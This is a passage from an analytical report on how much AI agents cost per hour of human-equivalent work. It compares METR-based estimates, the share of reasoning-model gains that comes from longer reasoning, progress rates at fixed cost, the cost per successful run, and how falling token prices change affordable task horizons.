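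Both analyses use METR data, but they define the cost of a task differently. Ord's chart uses the maximum an evaluator allows for each task, while the reply uses the cost of successful runs. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but it needed a cap of more than $10 before its horizon reached that range. This is because METR fits a horizon to the whole suite, so successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which cost more, raise GPT-5's horizon. Ord's method divides a budget large enough for these long tasks by the much shorter 50% horizon.

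The reply's author estimates that this inflates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. Task length can explain part of that. If an agent costs the same per hour of human work on every task, dividing the price of a 4-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon overstates the hourly cost 2.5-fold, and a 16-hour task overstates it tenfold. The larger errors presumably also come from runs that cost far more than usual for tasks of that length.

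Ord's figure is useful for estimating how much an evaluator must be willing to spend per task to reproduce a published horizon. The reply's figure is better for judging whether AI labour is affordable, because nobody pays for the unused part of a budget. But it leaves out failed runs, which customers do pay for. Suppose a two-hour task costs $240 when a person does it and $7.20 when the agent succeeds. If half the runs fail, and each failure costs $60, each success costs $67.20 on average, which is 28% of the human cost instead of 3%. When the author included failures, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models.

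The 3% figure is also less certain than the flat trend. Agents probably solve the cheapest tasks of any given length, but this selection affects every model at its own 50% horizon. The author had only total token counts and assumed that half were input and half output. In the calendar run at the start of this report, nearly all the tokens were input, so this assumption would put the cost at about $10 instead of $3.56. The author checked a few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs and found the approximation reasonable. METR's scaffolds also changed between models, but those changes would have to alter costs several-fold to hide a clear upward trend.

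Ord wrote in his essay that his subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not to answer it. The reply, which he commented on in draft, gives a better answer and suggests that hourly costs have not been rising much.

Results from longer tasks support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 reconstructed the gotree program for $251. Epoch AI thinks this would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, so the run cost between $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of human work, assuming a 40-hour week. This was one nearly perfect run on a program that already existed, so it is weak evidence about the average long task, but it shows that a very long task can have a low hourly cost.

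A low cost ratio also lets companies spend more. Redwood Research expects that in some fields, spending eight times as much might double the horizon. Each doubling would quadruple the hourly cost, so an agent that starts at 3% of human cost could go through about two and a half doublings before it cost as much as a person. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that is about 11 months of progress. Redwood's figure is only a rough guess, but if it is right, extra spending could bring a given horizon forward by about a year and could not sustain the trend for long.

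### How much reasoning models owe to longer reasoning

Ord had made a related argument in October 2025 about the shift to reasoning models. Companies train these with reinforcement learning, which has a model practise on problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers. The training can improve a model's answers at any length of reasoning. It also lets the model make use of much longer reasoning, and only this second effect makes each answer more expensive.

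To separate the effect of a better model from that of more spending, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning and used it to estimate the score with as many tokens as the older model used. Any lead over the older model at that length is a gain at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes with longer reasoning.

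| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain with longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5, hard mathematics problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model on the MATH problems. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier tested Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off, and attributed about half the benefit of reasoning models to training and half to longer reasoning. Ord objected that even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's, so part of the apparent benefit of training came from extra tokens.

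Ord's percentages measure how much of the improvement users have to pay for each time they use the model. The older model might have gained very little from 30 times as many tokens, because nobody had trained it to use them, so the percentages don't show that more spending alone would have produced that share of the improvement. As with the AISI horizons, the share depends on which model gets the larger budget.

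The essay also covers only one pair of models, on exam-style questions, when reasoning models were new. Ord considered it more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models, but outsiders lacked the data to isolate the effect of their training. Later results from McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the balance between better models and more spending has changed for some work. On cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest.

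A stricter way to exclude longer reasoning is to make a model answer immediately, without writing out any steps. It must then solve the problem in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), what models can do in a single forward pass appears to be increasing exponentially. Longer reasoning can't produce that improvement, so the improvement is evidence that the models themselves are getting better. Newer models may therefore need only a few tokens for some problems that once took a long chain of reasoning.

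Epoch AI doesn't think reinforcement learning is driving the improvement. It notes that the improvement may require larger models, which cost more to run per token. A comparison at equal token counts would miss that extra cost.

### Progress when the cost stays fixed

Another approach is to include the cost of running a test in the estimate of the trend. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did this with prices and scores from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted two equations to each test:

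ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *α* + *βt*

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *α* + *β*′*t* + *γ* ln(*P*)

Here *s* is a model's score as a fraction, *t* is time in years and *P* is the cost of running the whole test. The slope *β* is the ordinary rate of progress, and *β*′ is the rate with cost held fixed. The table gives their results for the best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

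| Test | Data points | Ordinary rate | Rate at fixed cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | −48% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | −19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | −15% |

On GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the ordinary rate, but only to 66% at fixed cost. Holding cost fixed slowed progress much less on the mathematics and software tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those tests without directly raising costs.

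These results don't prove that higher spending caused half of the progress on GPQA Diamond. More expensive models are often larger and better, so controlling for cost also removes some real improvement in the models. The result also depends on which models are included. For the seven that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, the rate was 1.00 with or without the control for cost, though seven models are too few to separate the effects of cost and time. The software estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 13 data points.

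GPQA Diamond is a set of questions, so its result is a poor guide to progress in agents. SWE-Bench-Verified is closer to the tasks METR uses, and the small slowdown on it is consistent with the reply's finding that spending caps barely change the trend.

Among current agents, higher spending doesn't reliably go with higher scores. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and development tasks and kept the best of three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average cost of $89.90 per task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, and GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 for $33.00. Opus 4.7 cost more than five times as much as GPT-5.5 but scored only 0.018 higher. *AI4AI-Bench*, which tests agents on improving machine-learning algorithms, likewise concluded that the amount of exploration each agent paid for didn't explain the differences between them.

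In July 2026, METR tested how much more progress agents made when given more money to spend. The agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR spent up to $10,000 on a single run, including the cost of the agents' experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 levelled off early, and their apparent gains vanished when METR measured them again. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept improving as they spent thousands of dollars, and cut the training time by about 1.5% and 1% respectively. In AISI's cyber tests, larger token budgets helped both older and newer models, but newer ones gained more.

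METR also estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. On that basis, Opus 4.8 matched or beat people at budgets of up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 did so up to $2,300. METR calls the budget above which people do better the expenditure horizon. It depends heavily on the estimate for human labour. If people needed $10,000 per 1%, the horizons would be $14,400 and $9,400.

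### What a success costs

The cost ratio in the reply to Ord leaves out failures, but evaluators can include them by calculating the cost per success. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, or equivalently

cost per success = average cost of a run / success rate

If ten runs cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50 on average. If a larger budget raises the cost to $25 per run and four of the ten succeed, the agent succeeds twice as often, but the average cost per success rises 25% to $62.50. The two additional successes cost another $150, or $75 each. The extra spending is worthwhile if a person would charge $500 for the same work, but not if a person would charge $60.

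AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success on difficult cyber tasks and found that it first fell and then rose as the budget increased. With a very small budget, agents rarely finish, so the evaluator pays mostly for failures. Somewhat larger budgets let promising runs finish. Beyond a certain point, most of the extra money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. The cost per success falls as long as the success rate rises by a larger percentage than the average cost per run.

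With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10. A success would therefore cost about $33 on tasks the agent solves 30% of the time and $200 on tasks it solves 5% of the time. A newer model that raises the success rate from 5% to 30% at the same cost per run cuts the cost of each success by a factor of six, and that gain comes entirely from the model.

To compare releases, evaluators should use the budget at which each model's cost per success is lowest, because a shared budget could be near the best value for one model and far past it for another. They should also report how many tasks each model solved, because a weak model can have a very low cost per success if it solves only easy tasks. Cost per success also leaves out the cost of checking which runs succeeded. Checking is almost free with an automatic test, but having an expert read five reports to find a good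 one may cost more than all five runs.

### What falling prices change

The price of a given level of performance drops quickly after a model first reaches it. Gundlach and colleagues found that this price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. For example, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares this to model-year pricing, in which older capabilities become cheap and the newest ones stay expensive.

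According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for that score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was still about three times lower, equivalent to a fivefold drop per year.

Falling prices shorten the delay that Ord predicted. Even if o3 really cost $350 an hour at its full horizon, the same performance would cost less than a $120-an-hour engineer after six to eight months. If the hourly cost of each new frontier model were also doubling every 10 months, the delay would grow by about four to six months a year. Affordable horizons would then double roughly every six months instead of every 4.3, a noticeable slowdown but far from an end to progress. Epoch AI warns that the decline in prices may slow, because very small models may never become good general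 agents, and cheap models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

The price per token can also be misleading when comparing two models. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn unfamiliar games, ran Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the same scaffold. Kimi K3 scored higher. It also cost less overall despite its higher token prices, using an average of 0.56 million tokens per episode, compared with 0.73 million for Sonnet 5.

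List prices also don't always reflect what a model costs to run. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that AI companies are keeping prices low to attract users and may raise them when they go public. If such discounts have grown, the flat cost ratios in the reply to Ord could hide a rise in the real cost. But discounts probably don't explain most of the fall in prices. Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that among the best-value models of this kind, the price of a given level of performance fell more than fourfold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms.

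A fixed dollar budget buys more each year, partly for reasons unrelated to the model being tested. A fixed token budget avoids that problem but counts a token from a small model the same as one from a huge model. Readers can make both comparisons if evaluators publish the input, cached and output token counts for every run, along with the prices on the day of the test. Anyone could then recalculate the cost of an old model's runs at today's prices.
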